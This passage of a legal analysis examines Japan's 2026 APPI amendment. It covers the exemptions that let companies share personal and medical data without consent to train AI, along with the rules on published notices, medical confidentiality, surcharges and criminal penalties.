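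| Dates | Transfer on 1 September 2028. Aozora will delete the recordings by 31 March 2030. | Addition |
| Safeguards | Only the training team can open the recordings. Aozora will test whether the model repeats personal details from them. | Addition |
| Location | Aozora stores and processes the recordings in Japan. | Addition |
| Requests and complaints | Contact details for both companies | Addition |
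| Changes | A dated list of every change to this page | Addition |

The second sentence about the work matters as much as the first because it makes clear that the notice does not cover a model for checking callers' identities. Without that sentence, Aozora might argue that such a model was just another kind of speech technology.

The draft already calls it desirable for the parties to record the data items and safeguards between themselves, so publishing a short version would add little work. If Aozora were a foreign company, the page could also include the information Minato would have to publish about data protection abroad.

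Suppose that in 2029 Aozora wants to train a second model, which detects anger in callers' voices. Both companies must publish the new plan first, and the new work must also qualify as statistics creation. The Act lets the Commission set some details of the rules on changes, and the Commission could presumably exempt minor corrections from advance publication.

Aozora might also collect public videos in which people talk about their health. Its notice for that project would only need to name Aozora, because there is no provider. A woman who once described her depression in a video would have to guess that Aozora might have copied it. A list of the main websites Aozora collected from would help her, but the Act does not itself require one.

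### What someone can do after finding the page

Suppose one of Minato's customers finds the page and remembers calling about her kidney disease. Under Article 35, which appears in the October draft's diagrams, she can ask Minato to stop providing her recordings, and she can ask Aozora to stop using them or to erase them. But she needs a legal ground, and objecting is not enough.

Under the version now in force, she can make such a request if the company acquired, used or provided the data unlawfully, if it no longer needs the data, if there has been a serious leak, or if the handling is likely to harm her rights or legitimate interests. She would have a strong case if Aozora used the recordings to imitate callers' voices, but if it kept to the notice, she would probably have to show a particular risk of harm. A woman who gave her new address during the call while hiding from a violent former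 husband would have a much stronger case than someone who simply dislikes AI.

A company can offer another form of protection if stopping or erasing would be very costly or difficult. If it refuses altogether, she can go to court, normally after giving it two weeks to respond. She can also complain to either company under Article 40 or call the Commission's advice line. Even a successful request may come too late, because erasing a recording does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

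The draft's diagrams omit the rights of access and correction in Articles 33 and 34. These rights cover personal data that a business has the authority to disclose and correct. Minato can find the woman's recordings through her account, so she should ordinarily be able to get copies from Minato. Aozora received the recordings without account numbers and may be unable to tell which voice is hers. To answer her request, it might have to identify her again, which the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

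The right of access is weaker still for material from the web, because it covers only personal information in a database where the developer can look up a person. A large collection of text or video may not be such a database. A person is therefore more likely to get an answer from the company she already dealt with than from a developer she has never heard of.

The same amendment does give two groups broader rights. People can ask a business to stop using their facial recognition data even if the business has not broken the law. Those under 16 receive a similar right, as Katsuya Uga, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo, explains in the Business Lawyers interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). If a 14-year-old had called Minato, a parent might therefore be able to have the recording withdrawn without proving harm, but an adult caller has no equivalent right.

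This gap looks odd beside the older opt-out scheme, which lets people stop transfers even of non-sensitive data. Under the sharing exemption, a business can pass on a medical history and has no general duty to stop. The difference is defensible only because the exemption limits the recipient to creating statistics, while a recipient under the opt-out scheme may want the data to contact people.

### Monitoring by the Commission

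Both Diet committees doubted that publication by companies would be enough. In their supplementary resolutions, both asked for notices that the people concerned can easily find. The lower house committee wanted the Commission to track these uses and publish necessary information itself. The upper house committee asked the Commission to monitor the notices, expressly including those of foreign companies, and to demand reports from businesses where appropriate.

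Neither committee defined "necessary information". A public directory would be the most useful form of publication, because a customer could look up a company without knowing where it posts its notices. The draft's diagrams show no requirement to file notices with the Commission, so the Commission would have to find them itself. It could do so fairly easily with its own crawler if the notices were on pages that search engines can read.

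But a crawler cannot find a notice that a company never published. To detect missing notices, the Commission would have to rely on complaints and tips from employees, or question companies whose products suggest they trained on personal data. Uga doubts that the Commission's staff of about 240 can catch every violation. Both committees asked for more staff and money for the Commission.

An American developer could publish its notice in English on its main website, where few of the people concerned would look. When the Commission warned OpenAI in 2023, it asked for explanations in Japanese. Requiring these notices to be in Japanese would likewise fit the committees' demand that people can easily learn of the use.

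### Whether publication can replace consent

By 16 April 2025, eight experts and 22 organisations had sent the Commission their views on the wider reform. The experts included the legal scholars Kaori Ishii, Fumio Shimpo and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto. The organisations included Keidanren (Japan's largest business federation), the consumer group Shufuren, the Privacy Tech Association and the Japan Federation of Bar Associations. The Commission's summary lists the contributors and records the arguments, but does not show who made which argument.

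Supporters of the exemption question what consent achieves. One submission said that the APPI had given consent great weight without adequately checking whether it protected people, and had required it even where it did not protect them. Minato's customer gains little from a consent box if her call is used only to build a model that understands regional accents, but she has far more at stake if a lender listens to the call and refuses her a loan.

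Another contributor took this reasoning further and proposed that the rule for statistical uses should forbid measures or decisions about individuals, instead of forbidding re-identification. On this view, the danger is what someone does to people with their data, so a strict ban on such uses would protect them better than a consent form they sign without reading.

The second argument for the exemption is practical. Uga says it is unrealistic to get consent from everyone whose sensitive information a crawler might pick up, and that the most conscientious companies were the most likely to hold back. This is convincing for scraped data but less so for Minato, which has its customers' addresses and could at least write to them.

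Opponents have a different view of what consent is for. One contributor told the Commission that asking for the person's decision should be the basic principle in every situation. Another found it unacceptable for companies to use personal information without the person's knowledge. In its preparatory work, the Commission had listed people's inability to control their own data as a risk to consider. If control matters in itself, taking it away is a loss even when no harm follows. Minato's customer might not want to help build a product that could replace call centre workers, even if Aozora stores her voice safely.

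A more moderate submission accepted that the law could waive consent where a use does not directly affect people, but argued that the law should treat control over one's data as the underlying right. On that view, each exemption needs a justification and should preserve as much control as possible, for example through a right to object. If consent were only a tool for preventing harm, the law could drop it wherever the risk is low.

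The argument that no decision follows is also incomplete. As with the credit model, training involves no decision about a caller, but a company could later use the model to judge people. Both Diet committees noted that companies can infer matters such as creed from purchase histories, and asked the government to keep studying rules on profiling. The amendment contains no general rule on profiling. The case for dropping consent would be stronger if the law already controlled how companies use such models on people.

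Even people who care about control over their data will rarely read the notices. If 30 companies hold someone's data and each makes five exempt transfers a year, she would have to find 150 new pages every year. None would list her name, so she often wouldn't know whether a page concerned her.

The best reply is that people do not read consent forms either, and that a public page can work even if only a few experts read it. A journalist or consumer group that notices a troubling project can alert everyone else, which a private consent form does not allow. This is a good reason to make the pages searchable. But these readers can see only what companies disclose. One contributor warned that recipients might join without intending to obey the limits, and wanted independent certification that they had systems to prevent misuse. Another proposed government permits or registration. The Act relies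 instead on the parties' own arrangements and on enforcement afterwards.

At an upper house hearing in June 2026, the secretary-general of the National Federation of Consumer Organisations said the bill weakened the principle of consent, according to *Shimbun Akahata*. She also described complaints that shops with self-checkout tills would not say whether they collected facial data. These complaints support a legal duty to publish, but they also suggest that some businesses will disclose as little as they can. The Kyoto University professor Tatsuhiko Inatani, who supported the bill, told the same hearing that data sharing needs a foundation of trust.

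Commentators have kept disagreeing since the Diet passed the law. Watanabe describes the exemption as an additional route with high transparency and tight restrictions, not as a relaxation of the rules. This fairly describes what companies must do, but the people whose data is shared no longer have a say in the transfer. In a September article for Toyo Keizai Online, Harumichi Yuasa (2026) of Meiji University warned of growing risks of privacy violations and crime.

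One submission to the Commission had supported the exemption but proposed that the law require privacy impact assessments, notification or publication, an opt-out, records of transfers and a right of access. The opt-out would have given people back some control without requiring companies to obtain millions of consents.

An opt-out would also have made the statistics less accurate. Suppose 10% of a drugstore's customers opt out, and 20% of them have a certain illness, compared with 5% of the rest. The true rate is 6.5%, but the remaining data show 5%, which is almost a quarter too low. That is a serious error in a study of disease, but opt-outs may matter much less for a speech model, unless the people who opt out share an accent.

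An opt-out would be hard to operate for scraped material, because a developer may not know whose information it has. Minato could easily operate one by keeping a list of customers who object and removing their recordings before sending the rest to Aozora. The Act does not require an opt-out, but Minato could offer one and put the link on the page.

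## Medical records and the dispute over sensitive information

An existing Japanese law lets hospitals share patients' records without consent but gives every patient the chance to refuse. The sharing exemption will let hospitals share the same records without offering that chance. This difference made medical data a central issue in both houses of the Diet.

On 12 May 2026, the government accepted in the lower house committee that hospitals could share unpublished medical histories, including names, to create statistics. It was answering a question from a member of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance. According to Watanabe, the member feared that raw data, including addresses, could reach companies and local governments without patients' consent.

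Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, answered with the example of scans that track pancreatic cancer over time. He said such work does not need names, so the government would ask hospitals to delete them first. His example suggests that he considers medical imaging models eligible for the exemption, even though such a model may later produce information about a new patient. *「個情法」改悪* (2026), in the magazine FACTA, reports that Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance accused Matsumoto on 27 May of doing whatever businesses told him to.

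Suppose that, once the exemption is in force, an AI firm asks a city hospital for the scans, diagnoses and notes of 50,000 patients to train a model to spot early signs of pancreatic cancer. The hospital's public ownership does little to change its options, because public hospitals in principle follow the APPI's private-sector rules, as the Commission told a government study group in September 2025.

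### The Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act

The older law, the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, took effect on 11 May 2018. Under this Act, the hospital would have to send its records through a *certified producer* rather than directly to the AI firm. A certified producer is a business that the state has approved after strict screening, as the Cabinet Office explains in *次世代医療基盤法の進捗状況等について* (2025). It processes the records and supplies the result to researchers at universities, drug companies and makers of medical devices.

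The AI firm could apply to become a producer itself, but it would probably fail. A producer must be able to collect records, including treatment outcomes, for at least a million people, according to a Cabinet Office presentation of April 2024. That is twenty times as many patients as the hospital can offer. Producers must also meet demanding security standards. A Cabinet Office paper of March 2022 lists guards, cameras, main systems kept off the open internet, and real-time monitoring that cuts off unexpected connections at once. Producers also have a duty of confidentiality, with penalties for breaking it.

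Before providing any records, the hospital must notify patients individually, in principle in writing. Patients do not need a legal ground to object. If 1,000 of the 50,000 object, the producer receives the records of the other 49,000.

The firm would then have to choose between two kinds of processed records. Anonymised records are available to more users, but the producer may have to remove unusual values and the names of rare diseases, which could be exactly the information needed to train a cancer model. Since April 2024, producers have also been able to supply pseudonymised records, which can keep those details. Only state-certified users may receive these records, so the firm would need its own certification. A Cabinet Office paper of February 2025 lists the other safeguards, including a ban on re-identifying patients and penalties for misuse.

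### Whether the general law is now looser than the special one

The Next-Generation Act, a special law for medical data, requires certification, while the APPI, the general privacy law, will let an uncertified business obtain the same data to develop AI. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance called this a "reversal". The Next-Generation Act takes precedence over the APPI, but that does not solve the problem. The Act gives hospitals an additional way to share records without consent and does not appear to close the other ways, so the city hospital could use the APPI exemption instead.

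According to Watanabe, the government answered that the laws have different purposes, because the APPI is a general law for every sector and the exemption covers only statistics creation. It also said that certification would restrict entry and so defeat the exemption's aim of encouraging data use.

The first answer is right that the two laws differ in what they let people produce and pass on, and this difference is a good reason for them to have different rules on outputs. A certified producer supplies researchers with records that each describe one patient, without the name. Under the exemption, the AI firm may release only a product that is not about any individual, so it could not supply other companies with a file of 50,000 patients.

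But the objection is mainly about the records the companies receive. The certified producer needs guards and monitored systems because it holds the original records. Under the exemption the AI firm would hold them too, so a breach at either company would expose the same diagnoses. The exemption requires security measures, but no authority checks them before the records arrive. The difference in purpose does not explain why only the certified producer needs approval.

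The second answer is stronger for the exemption as a whole than for medical records. Requiring a supermarket or a speech developer to obtain state approval before analysing customer data would deter many harmless projects. The government could have avoided that by requiring certification only for recipients of medical histories, perhaps with a much lower threshold than a million patients. Such a scheme would still have slowed medical AI, especially at small firms, but it would have restricted only the data that does the most damage if leaked.

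One contributor to the Commission's 2025 consultation had made a similar proposal, to certify users in advance or have whoever manages the data review each application. According to the Commission's summary of the opinions, the contributor thought that letting anyone use data as delicate as medical information could be dangerous. The proposal covered at least the public health and academic exceptions, but its reasoning applies equally to transfers for creating statistics.

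The government's reply therefore explains why Japan might want both laws, but it does not show that patients' records will be equally safe under each.

### Why a doctor's duty of confidentiality survives

The exemption lifts only the APPI's consent requirements. It does not change Article 134 of the Penal Code, under which a doctor who reveals a patient's secret without a legitimate reason can face up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 yen. The article also covers pharmacists, so a drugstore chain that shares prescriptions has to consider it.

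According to Watanabe, a parliamentary vice-minister from the health ministry told the Diet that using the exemption does not automatically make a disclosure lawful under the duty of confidentiality. Whether a disclosure is justified depends on an overall assessment, including whether the doctor acted appropriately. Meeting the exemption's conditions, such as publication, a written agreement, security measures and the ban on other uses, is one factor in the doctor's favour.

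The city hospital could therefore comply with every paragraph of Article 30-2 and still be unsure whether its doctors may release the records. The ministry's answer leaves open how much weight the other factors carry. These presumably include how much the records reveal, how useful the model would be to patients and whether patients had a chance to object. The hospital's decision would be easier to defend if it left out psychiatric notes and honoured refusals.

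Removing names may also help more with confidentiality than it does under the APPI. Under the APPI, a coded record is still personal data if the hospital can match it to a patient, even if the AI firm cannot. Confidentiality concerns revealing secrets, so a doctor could argue that sharing a scan with a firm that cannot identify the patient reveals no secret. The argument is weaker for free-text notes, where a job, a village and an unusual illness may together identify someone.

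Prosecutors can bring a case under Article 134 only if the victim files a complaint, and a patient who never learns of the transfer will not file one. The risk of prosecution may therefore be small, but few hospital directors would want to rely on patients not finding out.

### Research ethics and joint research

The hospital may have to offer an opt-out under separate ethics guidelines for medical research on people, which three ministries issued in 2021 as a ministerial notice, not a statute. Researchers must write a protocol and submit it to an ethics committee. The ministries revised the guidelines on 27 August 2026, and the new version took effect on 1 December, according to 日本時事新聞's *医学研究の倫理指針、「既存の試料・情報」などの定義を見直しへ 3省の作業部会が初会合* (2026).

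A project to detect pancreatic cancer would probably count as medical research, but a model that predicts how many beds the hospital needs next week might not. Where the guidelines apply, researchers can generally use existing records without individual consent if they tell patients about the use, or make that information easy to find, and let them refuse. The 50,000 patients could then have a right to refuse under the guidelines, even though the exemption doesn't give them one.

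"Existing" records also include those that a hospital makes after the researchers write their protocol, provided that it did not collect them for that research. This could matter if the AI firm wants new scans every year, because once the hospital knows that next year's scans will go to the firm, it could explain the project to each patient at the appointment. A ministry paper for a task force that met on 30 October 2026 raises this problem, but some people consulted on the guidelines think that records should count as existing unless the hospital collects something extra for research.

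The hospital could also share the records under the APPI's academic research exception. The exception does not currently cover ordinary hospitals, but the amended Article 16(9) expressly includes them among academic research institutions. The lawyer Takafumi Ochiai, who sits on a government working group on medical data, says in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* (2026) that this resolves a long-standing question about research in hospitals.

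A hospital cannot use the exception to give records to a company just because the company calls its work research. A Commission paper of March 2026 sets out the text of Article 27(1), which has three academic grounds. One applies when an academic institution has to provide data to publish its results or teach. Another applies when the recipient is an academic institution, which the AI firm is not. The remaining ground allows an academic institution to provide data for academic research that it carries out jointly with the recipient. All three exclude cases that could unjustly harm people's rights and interests.

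The city hospital could therefore use the exception if its radiologists and the firm's engineers designed and ran a study together. The firm's commercial interest would not automatically rule this out, because research need only be part of the purpose. If the hospital merely sent the records and waited for a finished product, it would be hard to call the project joint research.

| | Next-Generation Act | Sharing exemption | Academic research exception |
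|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the hospital's records | A certified producer | The AI firm | The AI firm, as a research partner |
| State approval of that recipient | Required | Not required | Not required |
| What patients are told | Individual notice, in principle in writing | Public notices by both parties | Nothing under the exception itself |
| Refusal without a legal ground | Yes | No | Not under the exception itself |
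| Permitted use | Medical research and development | Statistics creation | Academic research |

For the last two, the ethics guidelines may add an ethics review and a chance to refuse, and doctors remain bound by confidentiality. The academic exception has one advantage over the sharing exemption, which is that it does not rule out results about individuals. The hospital and the firm could, for example, study how the disease developed in particular patients.

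Before the bill existed, the lawyer Masako Mizumachi (水町雅子) described the danger of having so many legal bases. In *医療情報の活用と個人情報保護* (2025), slides for a Cabinet Office study group, she explains that the government examines and enforces each basis separately, so methods with less risk to privacy may have little appeal. She compares the law to a safety helmet, which people will replace with a cap if it is too much trouble to put on.

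On that reasoning, the exemption could draw hospitals away from the certified producers, because it requires neither 50,000 individual notices nor approval of the AI firm, and the firm would receive fuller records. But the uncertainty about confidentiality might lead a cautious hospital to prefer a law written specifically for medical records. If the government resolved that uncertainty in favour of the exemption without making the Next-Generation Act easier to use, hospitals would lose one of the main reasons to choose the Act, which is the safer option.

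### The amendment that failed

In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze (a small group of members from Okinawa) proposed to remove sensitive information from the exemptions. The office of upper house member Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所, 2026) had warned in a June briefing that the bill could shift the law towards letting data circulate without people's involvement.

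Only a minority of the committee supported the amendment. All three groups behind it then voted against the government's text, *Shimbun Akahata* reported.

The amendment would have kept the 50,000 records out of the sharing exemption, but it would also have affected far more than hospitals. The collection exemption applies only to sensitive information, so excluding that information would have left it with nothing to cover. Developers of language models would again have had to filter information about illnesses and convictions out of billions of web pages. An amendment limited to unpublished medical histories would have met the main objection and burdened developers much less, although the governing parties might have rejected that too.

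After the vote, the committee adopted a supplementary resolution that seven parliamentary groups had proposed jointly. The fourth item of each house's resolution deals with sensitive information, and the Commission's secretariat reprints both in its October draft. The lower house committee had asked only for thorough security measures and supervision of contractors. The upper house committee made three broader requests:

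- The Commission should make the use of sensitive information for statistics creation a priority for supervision.
- The government should revise the guidelines for the medical field to make clear how sharing medical histories relates to doctors' confidentiality and the research ethics guidelines.
- Where other laws have their own provisions, the government should respect them, keep the rules consistent and inform businesses.

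Watanabe sees this as a legislative technique in which the Diet leaves a safeguard out of the statute and entrusts it to a resolution and later rules. This substitute is much weaker than the amendment, which would have prevented the transfer. Priority supervision may only help the Commission find a problem once the AI firm has the records. The resolution also contains no request for certification or an opt-out. Its third request could encourage officials to steer hospitals towards the Next-Generation Act, but respecting that Act does not require a hospital to use it.

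The request for medical guidelines may have more practical effect. If the health ministry listed the circumstances in which it considers a disclosure justified, the city hospital could use the list to plan its disclosures. The courts would still decide whether a doctor had broken the Penal Code, but a doctor who had followed official guidelines would have a much better defence.

### What doctors and patients have said

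The Japan Medical Association, the Japan Dental Association and the Japan Pharmaceutical Association contributed to the Commission's 2025 consultation. One unattributed submission called it "extremely dangerous" to allow sharing sensitive information on the basis of publication alone. FACTA attributes that phrase to the Japan Medical Association.

The submission argues that doctors follow strict rules when they use records to treat patients, so it would be odd to let a company have the same named records for another purpose without the patients' consent. It notes that recipients could include businesses with little understanding of privacy or security. It also warns that the proposal could damage trust between doctors and patients, and ultimately between the public and the government.

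The contributor also asked who would confirm that the results keep no link to a patient, and who would be responsible if a link remained. The Act makes the recipient responsible for how it uses the records, but no independent body has to check the finished model before its release. The objection about confirmation therefore still stands, even though the contributor was responding to an early outline of the exemption.

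Another contributor, however, asked the Commission to state expressly that research counts as statistics creation when it analyses records by disease or treatment to describe the features of an illness. Others supported the exemption and wanted a special law to promote the use of data in fields such as medicine.

Patient representatives have taken part in the government's separate work on medical data legislation. According to the Cabinet Office's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026), Shinsuke Amano, who chairs the Japan Federation of Cancer Patient Groups, and Takeshi Shukunobe of the patient organisation PPeCC attended a hearing on 11 March 2026 about which medical data should be available without consent. In May, six members of the working group, including Ochiai and the cancer patients' advocate Naomi Sakurai, submitted a joint opinion. It describes a planned shift from requiring consent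 at the outset to controlling how people use the data, on condition that the law protects patients' rights. The six signed as members of the group, so the opinion does not commit any patient organisation to the APPI exemption.

A Cabinet Office study group has heard similar arguments. One view in its May 2026 paper was that few patients can understand medical data use well enough to give real consent, so a committee that includes patients' representatives should review each use instead. But this view was based on the assumption that patients could find out how others were using their data and opt out. The sharing exemption removes the consent requirement without adding either the review or the opt-out.

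The group's June 2026 paper also records that handling notices and opt-outs at each hospital burdens staff. One suggestion was to let patients opt out through Mynaportal, the government's online service for individuals, or to have a public body manage all refusals. The city hospital would then not need its own system for 50,000 people. Another participant warned that moving too fast could confuse patients and doctors, and that the resulting distrust would become the biggest obstacle to data use.

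### Guidelines since the Act passed

The revised medical guidelines do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The health ministry has had guidelines on using medical data for AI development since September 2024, but they predate the exemption, so they do not cover how it relates to confidentiality. Ochiai's description of them focuses on the stages of research and on pseudonymised information.

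The research ethics task force that met on 30 October will consider consent procedures in light of Act No. 56. A second task force will examine the academic research exception and the reuse of samples and data from biobanks, which store biological material for research. The ministries plan to revise the guidelines to reflect the APPI amendment once they can discuss it in concrete terms, so hospitals may not get revised guidelines until the Commission provides details.

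The government may also replace part of this system with a broader framework. In a report of 29 June 2026, its regulatory reform council called for decisions that year on some measures for using electronic medical records. According to a Cabinet Office paper of 31 August, the office's study group wants researchers to be able to analyse different databases together through a common patient identifier, while protecting patients' rights (内閣府, 2026). If that work leads to a new medical data law before July 2028, the city hospital could have another route to consider by the time the exemption takes effect.

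## Penalties and supervision when data are misused

A company needs no licence to use the exemptions, and nobody has to review its plans or audit its model before release. Oversight depends mostly on what the Commission does after something goes wrong. The government defended this by arguing that certification would keep companies from using the exemptions, and that no general technique can prove a model no longer contains personal information from its training data.

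An auditor who approves a model has to be confident that it contains nobody's personal details, whereas an investigator can show a problem by extracting a single patient's record. But someone has to suspect the model first, and thousands of users may have downloaded it by then. Even an extracted record doesn't necessarily prove a violation if the developer took reasonable measures. The Commission will find it easier to prove that a recipient sold the original records or used them for another purpose, because contracts, access logs and payments provide evidence. The new sanctions mainly target this kind of misuse.

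### Faster and broader orders

The Commission can demand reports from a business and inspect its premises. Baker McKenzie explains that under the current Act, the Commission can usually issue an order only if the business has ignored a recommendation and harm is imminent. It can skip the recommendation only in limited cases, such as when harm has already occurred. The amendment also lets it do so when harm is imminent. If a developer advertised 50,000 patients' scans for sale, the Commission could order it to stop before anyone bought them.

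Besides ordering a business to end a violation, the Commission will also be able to require it to notify the people affected, announce the violation publicly or take other steps to protect them. According to Watanabe, an order could specify whom the business must tell, what it must say and by when. Such a notice might be the first direct message a patient receives about her hospital sharing her records under the exemption. But a recipient that holds only coded records has no addresses, so the Commission might have to settle for a public announcement unless the hospital helps.

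A new provision, Article 148-2, covers third parties that assist a violation, such as hosting firms, cloud companies and online platforms. If a seller keeps unlawfully obtained records on a rented server and ignores the Commission, the Commission can ask the server's owner to take them offline. The Japanese term, *yōsei*, means a request, although Baker McKenzie writes that the Commission can "require" such steps. Watanabe's law firm, 三宅法律事務所 (2026), describes the extent of any duty to comply and the effect on civil liability as open questions in a newsletter on the bill. A hosting firm may hesitate to comply if it fears its customer will sue for breach of contract.

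These requests could be most useful against foreign companies. According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that it would deliver surcharge orders abroad through Japan's consulates and collect from any property the company had in Japan, but admitted that collection would be difficult if it had none. A Japanese platform that carries the company's service would be much easier to reach.

### Which violations can lead to a surcharge

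Until now, a business that stopped a violation after a recommendation or order could sometimes keep what it had earned from it. The surcharge is meant to take that money away. Fumio Shimpo (新保) notes in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* that business groups opposed the idea during the review. The version the Diet passed is narrow. Jiji Press, in *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*, described it as a fine on malicious businesses that repeatedly break the law, but a first violation can be enough to trigger it.

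The surcharge applies to four kinds of conduct:

- giving personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, or using it at such a person's request;
- acquiring personal information by improper means, or using information acquired that way;
- providing personal data to a third party without consent or an exception;
- using data obtained under the exemptions for another purpose, or passing them on unlawfully.

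The table shows how this list applies to companies that use, or try to use, the exemptions. A "yes" applies only if the case also meets the conditions on care, scale and seriousness.

| Conduct | Surcharge possible? |
|---|---|
| A recipient sells the records it received | Yes |
| A recipient earns money by using them to score individuals | Yes |
| A provider shares records without the required notice or agreement | Yes, as unlawful provision |
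| A developer obtains records by deception | Yes |
| A developer scrapes public sensitive information without publishing a notice first | Apparently not |
| A recipient loses records because of poor security | No |

Oddly, a developer may be less exposed to a surcharge if it publishes no notice. Without a notice it cannot rely on the collection exemption, so it breaches Article 20(2), the consent rule for sensitive information. But neither that breach nor the ordinary offence of using information beyond its stated purpose is on the list of breaches that can lead to a surcharge. Suppose a client pays a developer to send advertisements to people in the scraped data, and the developer gives the data to no one. The developer can face a surcharge if it published a notice and relied on the exemption, but may avoid one if it published no notice, unless it also used improper means. Selling the data,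 or scores about named people, could lead to a surcharge in either case, as provision to a third party without consent. Opposition members in the upper house criticised both omissions from the list.

For the surcharge to apply, the business must also have failed to take due care to prevent the violation, the violation must involve more than 1,000 people, and the harm to their rights and interests must not be minor. Commission rules will specify which harm counts as minor.

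The penalty is based on the money or other benefit the business received for the violation or for stopping it, not on its turnover. A business would be paid for stopping if, for example, its website unlawfully published people's details and charged them for removal.

### Selling 5,000 people's prescriptions

Suppose an AI developer receives prescription records from a drugstore chain to train a model. The developer then sells the records of 5,000 customers to a marketing company for 30 million yen, or 6,000 yen per person.

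The sale breaks the ban on passing on records received under the sharing exemption, and it involves more than 1,000 people. If the developer's managers approved it, they can hardly argue that the developer took care to prevent it. The harm is also unlikely to count as minor, because the marketing company now knows which customers take which medicines. The Commission could therefore order the developer to pay 30 million yen, regardless of its annual turnover. Since the calculation starts from what the developer received, the developer probably could not deduct the cost of preparing the file.

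The developer must pay more if it has received a surcharge order for an earlier violation, and less if it voluntarily reports the new one to the Commission. Japan's law on misleading advertising is similar: a repeat offender pays one and a half times the basic surcharge, and a company that reports itself pays half. At those rates, the developer in this example would pay 45 million or 15 million yen. Because the basic surcharge equals the gain, any discount lets the violator keep some of the proceeds, in this case half. The discount may still be worthwhile if it reveals hidden sales.

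A surcharge equal to the gain is a weak deterrent when detection is uncertain. If a developer stands to gain 30 million yen from misusing data and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it expects to pay 7.5 million yen on average and keep 22.5 million. The surcharge would have to be 120 million yen to reduce the expected profit to zero. The rest of the deterrence has to come from other consequences, such as prosecution and the loss of customers.

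If the file covers only 900 people, all with a rare disease, and the marketing company still pays 30 million yen, the developer owes no surcharge, although the harm to each person may be worse. The surcharge applies only when more than 1,000 people are affected, so with 1,001 the Commission could take the whole 30 million. Even without a surcharge, the Commission can order the developer to stop and to notify the 900 patients, and prosecutors can consider criminal charges.

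The threshold also gives sellers a reason to divide a file. A developer might sell the 5,000 records to five buyers in batches of 1,000. The Commission could remove this incentive by treating the five sales as one violation and saying so in its guidelines.

Surcharges will apply only to conduct after the main body of the Act takes effect. A company that starts an unlawful scheme before then and continues it afterward can owe a surcharge for the later part.

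### When a recipient deceives the provider

A member of the upper house asked what would happen to a data provider if the recipient falsely said it would develop AI within the limits of the exemption, signed a contract with the provider, and then used the data to profile individuals.

The government answered that whether a provider would owe a surcharge depends on the case. According to Watanabe, a provider that had taken due care would probably owe none, but one that had simply accepted the recipient's explanation could not claim to have taken care. The care required will vary with the size of the business, the type and amount of data, and how the business handles them. The government promised guidelines on this.

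Suppose the drugstore chain received 20 million yen for the records. If the developer's website advertised lists of people likely to buy diabetes products, and nobody at the chain looked at it, the chain could lose the 20 million yen to a surcharge. If the chain had supplied the records for free, the surcharge would be little or nothing, however careless the chain had been.

Watanabe advises providers to have the recipient state in writing its purpose, the data it needs, its organisation and its ability to keep the data concealed. The provider should record how it assessed that statement. The contract should limit the use of the data, allow audits, require the recipient to report violations, and let the provider demand corrections or end the arrangement. After the transfer, the provider should regularly compare what the recipient does with what the two companies announced.

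The sharing exemption frees the provider from the duty to supervise that comes with entrustment, but the provider may still need to supervise the recipient in much the same way to protect itself from a surcharge. A large drugstore chain can afford to do so, but a small clinic may find it easier not to share data at all unless the guidelines accept simpler checks.

### Criminal offences

The Act already made it a crime for a business or its staff to supply or steal personal data for unlawful gain. The amendment adds cases where the aim is to harm someone. A data scientist who copied patients' records from a recipient to sell them already risked prosecution, and now one who leaks them in revenge for losing a job does too.

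A new offence applies to anyone who obtains personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control, in order to make an unlawful gain or cause harm. Interference could include getting round access controls or exploiting a software flaw. The offence could also apply to a recipient that obtains records by promising to make statistics when it already intends to sell them. If the recipient forms that plan after the transfer, prosecutors would have to rely on the offence of unlawful supply instead.

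The same law firm gives different maximum penalties in its newsletters on the bill and on the finished Act.

| Offence | Before the amendment | 三宅法律事務所, April 2026 | Watanabe, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful supply or theft of data (Articles 178 and 179) | 1 year or 500,000 yen | 3 years or 5 million yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |
| Unlawful acquisition (Article 180) | No separate offence | 1 year or 1 million yen | 2 years or 1 million yen |

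The Diet passed the government's text unamended, so the accounts can't differ because of a change during the debates. At least one must be wrong, and a company should take the figures from the Act as printed in the official gazette. On either account, the penalties are heavier than before and prison is possible even when too few people are involved for a surcharge.

### Poor security and the lack of collective claims

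The Communist Party objected most strongly that the surcharge does not cover poor security. Its members argued in the upper house that most serious leaks result from inadequate security, and that leaving it out therefore greatly weakens the deterrent.

According to Watanabe, the government gave two reasons against a surcharge for security failures. These failures range from deliberate neglect to simple mistakes, so a surcharge on all of them would be disproportionate. The surcharge would also be hard to calculate, because the company's gain is the money it did not spend on security.

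The due-care condition weakens the worry about simple mistakes, since a company that made a reasonable effort would be exempt. The penalty is hard to calculate because the government chose to base it on the company's gain. Suppose a recipient saves 20 million yen by leaving out encryption and monitoring, and a thief copies 50,000 patients' records. Nobody paid the recipient for the leak, and it could argue for years about what proper security would have cost. A fixed scale based on the number of people affected and the sensitivity of the data would avoid that dispute, but it would punish the company instead of recovering a gain.

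The same amendment relaxes the duty to notify people after a leak. A business can use another measure in place of individual notice if leaving people uninformed is unlikely to harm them. Watanabe gives the example of a file sent by mistake to a trusted business partner, which confirms that it has deleted the file. Baker McKenzie points out that the business must still report the leak to the Commission. The 50,000 patients in the earlier example should still receive notice, because nobody knows what the thief will do with their records.

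The law also gives victims no new way to claim compensation together. The surcharge goes to the state, so the 5,000 customers whose prescriptions the developer sold would receive none of the 30 million yen. Each could sue alone, but few people would hire a lawyer over a sale that earned the developer 6,000 yen per person. A collective claim would let one organisation sue for all of them, and a collective injunction would let a consumer group ask a court to stop the sales without waiting for the Commission.

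An expert panel examined both the surcharge and collective actions and reported in December 2024, according to the secretariat's January 2026 slides. The bill included the surcharge but not collective actions. The government told the Diet that it was still working out how collective actions over personal data would fit with the existing system for consumer organisations. Both committees asked it to continue this work and to consider the views of consumers and businesses.

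### When a lawful model is used to judge people

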